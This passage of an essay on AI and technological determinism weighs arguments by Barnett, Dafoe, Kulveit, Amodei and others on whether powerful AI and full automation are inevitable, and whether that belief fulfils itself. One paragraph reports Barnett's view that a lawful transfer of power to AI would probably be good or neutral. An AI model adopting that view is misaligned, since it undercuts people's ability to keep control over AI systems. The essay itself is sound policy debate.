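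The third reason is competitive advantage, which Barnett and colleagues support better than the first two. They accept that countries have restrained nuclear power, which has good substitutes, and human cloning, which would take decades to bring benefits. They conclude that societies can't refuse a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages. This is close to Dafoe's theory, and much narrower than the claim that the whole course of civilization is fixed. Drago calls this narrower claim unfalsifiable, since anyone can say of a refused technology that its advantage must not have been decisive. Dafoe's theory could be circular in the same way, and the solution is again to measure the advantage separately. For full automation, that would mean showing that firms without people outperform firms that combine people and AI, and by how much.

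Even if the outcome were fixed, its timing could matter a great deal. In a discussion on *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, a commenter noted that a car can stop by braking or by hitting a wall. Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, objected that people might become better at acting together, so past failures to steer technology are a poor guide. Barnett answered that a peaceful and lawful transfer of power to AI would probably be good, or at least neutral. Part of their disagreement is therefore about whether people should want to keep control, which no theory of technological change can settle.

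Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), calls the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". He says the recipe for powerful AI is simple, that other companies would build it nearly as fast if one company stopped, and that authoritarian countries would continue if democracies stopped. He sees no way to enforce an agreement with those countries. He also remarks that AI was probably inevitable once people had invented the transistor, but his other arguments are about competition, and they would be much weaker if someone found a way to enforce an agreement.

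Amodei recommends denying authoritarian countries advanced chips to give democracies a few more years to build AI carefully. Democracies would then restrain their own companies through common legal rules. The plan changes who develops powerful AI first, but it restrains rivals without their consent, so it would last only until they could make or obtain enough chips.

### Whether belief in inevitability fulfils itself

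Drago suspects that claims of inevitability are useful for recruitment. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, and an engineer with doubts about automating every job is more likely to join Mechanize if she thinks somebody else will do the work anyway. Mechanize's essay does end by inviting software engineers to apply. If enough engineers reason this way, the work goes faster than if they had all refused. Mumford's myth of an irresistible machine has the same effect on people who might otherwise resist.

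Schneider's *Shells and peripherals* quotes the historian Leo Marx, who argued in 2010 that treating technology as an agent relieves citizens of the burden of making decisions. *Resisting Deterministic Thinking* adds that people who are certain about the future, whether they expect it to be wonderful or terrible, become entrenched and stop trusting one another. Amodei agrees in one case, calling the belief that AI will inevitably bring doom both false and "self-fulfilling". His own view that nobody can slow AI down could also be self-fulfilling, because if every government assumes that an agreement would be unenforceable, none will put much work into enforcement.

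Dafoe gave the opposing argument when 80,000 Hours asked him about critics who say determinism robs people of agency. He answered that people who want to change history are badly served by a naive picture of what they can change. They may spend years working for changes that competition cancels out, when the same effort elsewhere would have had a lasting effect. The Kellogg–Briand Pact of 1928, in which governments renounced war, is a fair example. It had no means of enforcement, and most of its signatories were at war within fifteen years.

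The history of computer chips suggests that shared belief can help sustain a technological trend but cannot overcome physical limits. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, a trend known as Moore's law, which Dafoe cites as one of the patterns that determinists are right to notice. But from the 1990s, chip makers and their suppliers published shared plans based on the trend, and each company kept to the schedule because it expected the others to do so. Their belief helped make the prediction true. They also expected processor speeds to keep rising, but in 2004 Intel cancelled a four-gigahertz processor, largely because faster chips were producing too much heat.

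Belief can therefore make a difference where each party is waiting to see what the others will do, as companies and governments often are with AI. It matters much less where a physical obstacle stands in the way or a rival will go ahead regardless. Whether countries could check on one another's AI development is partly an engineering problem, so people can find out by trying to build the checks.
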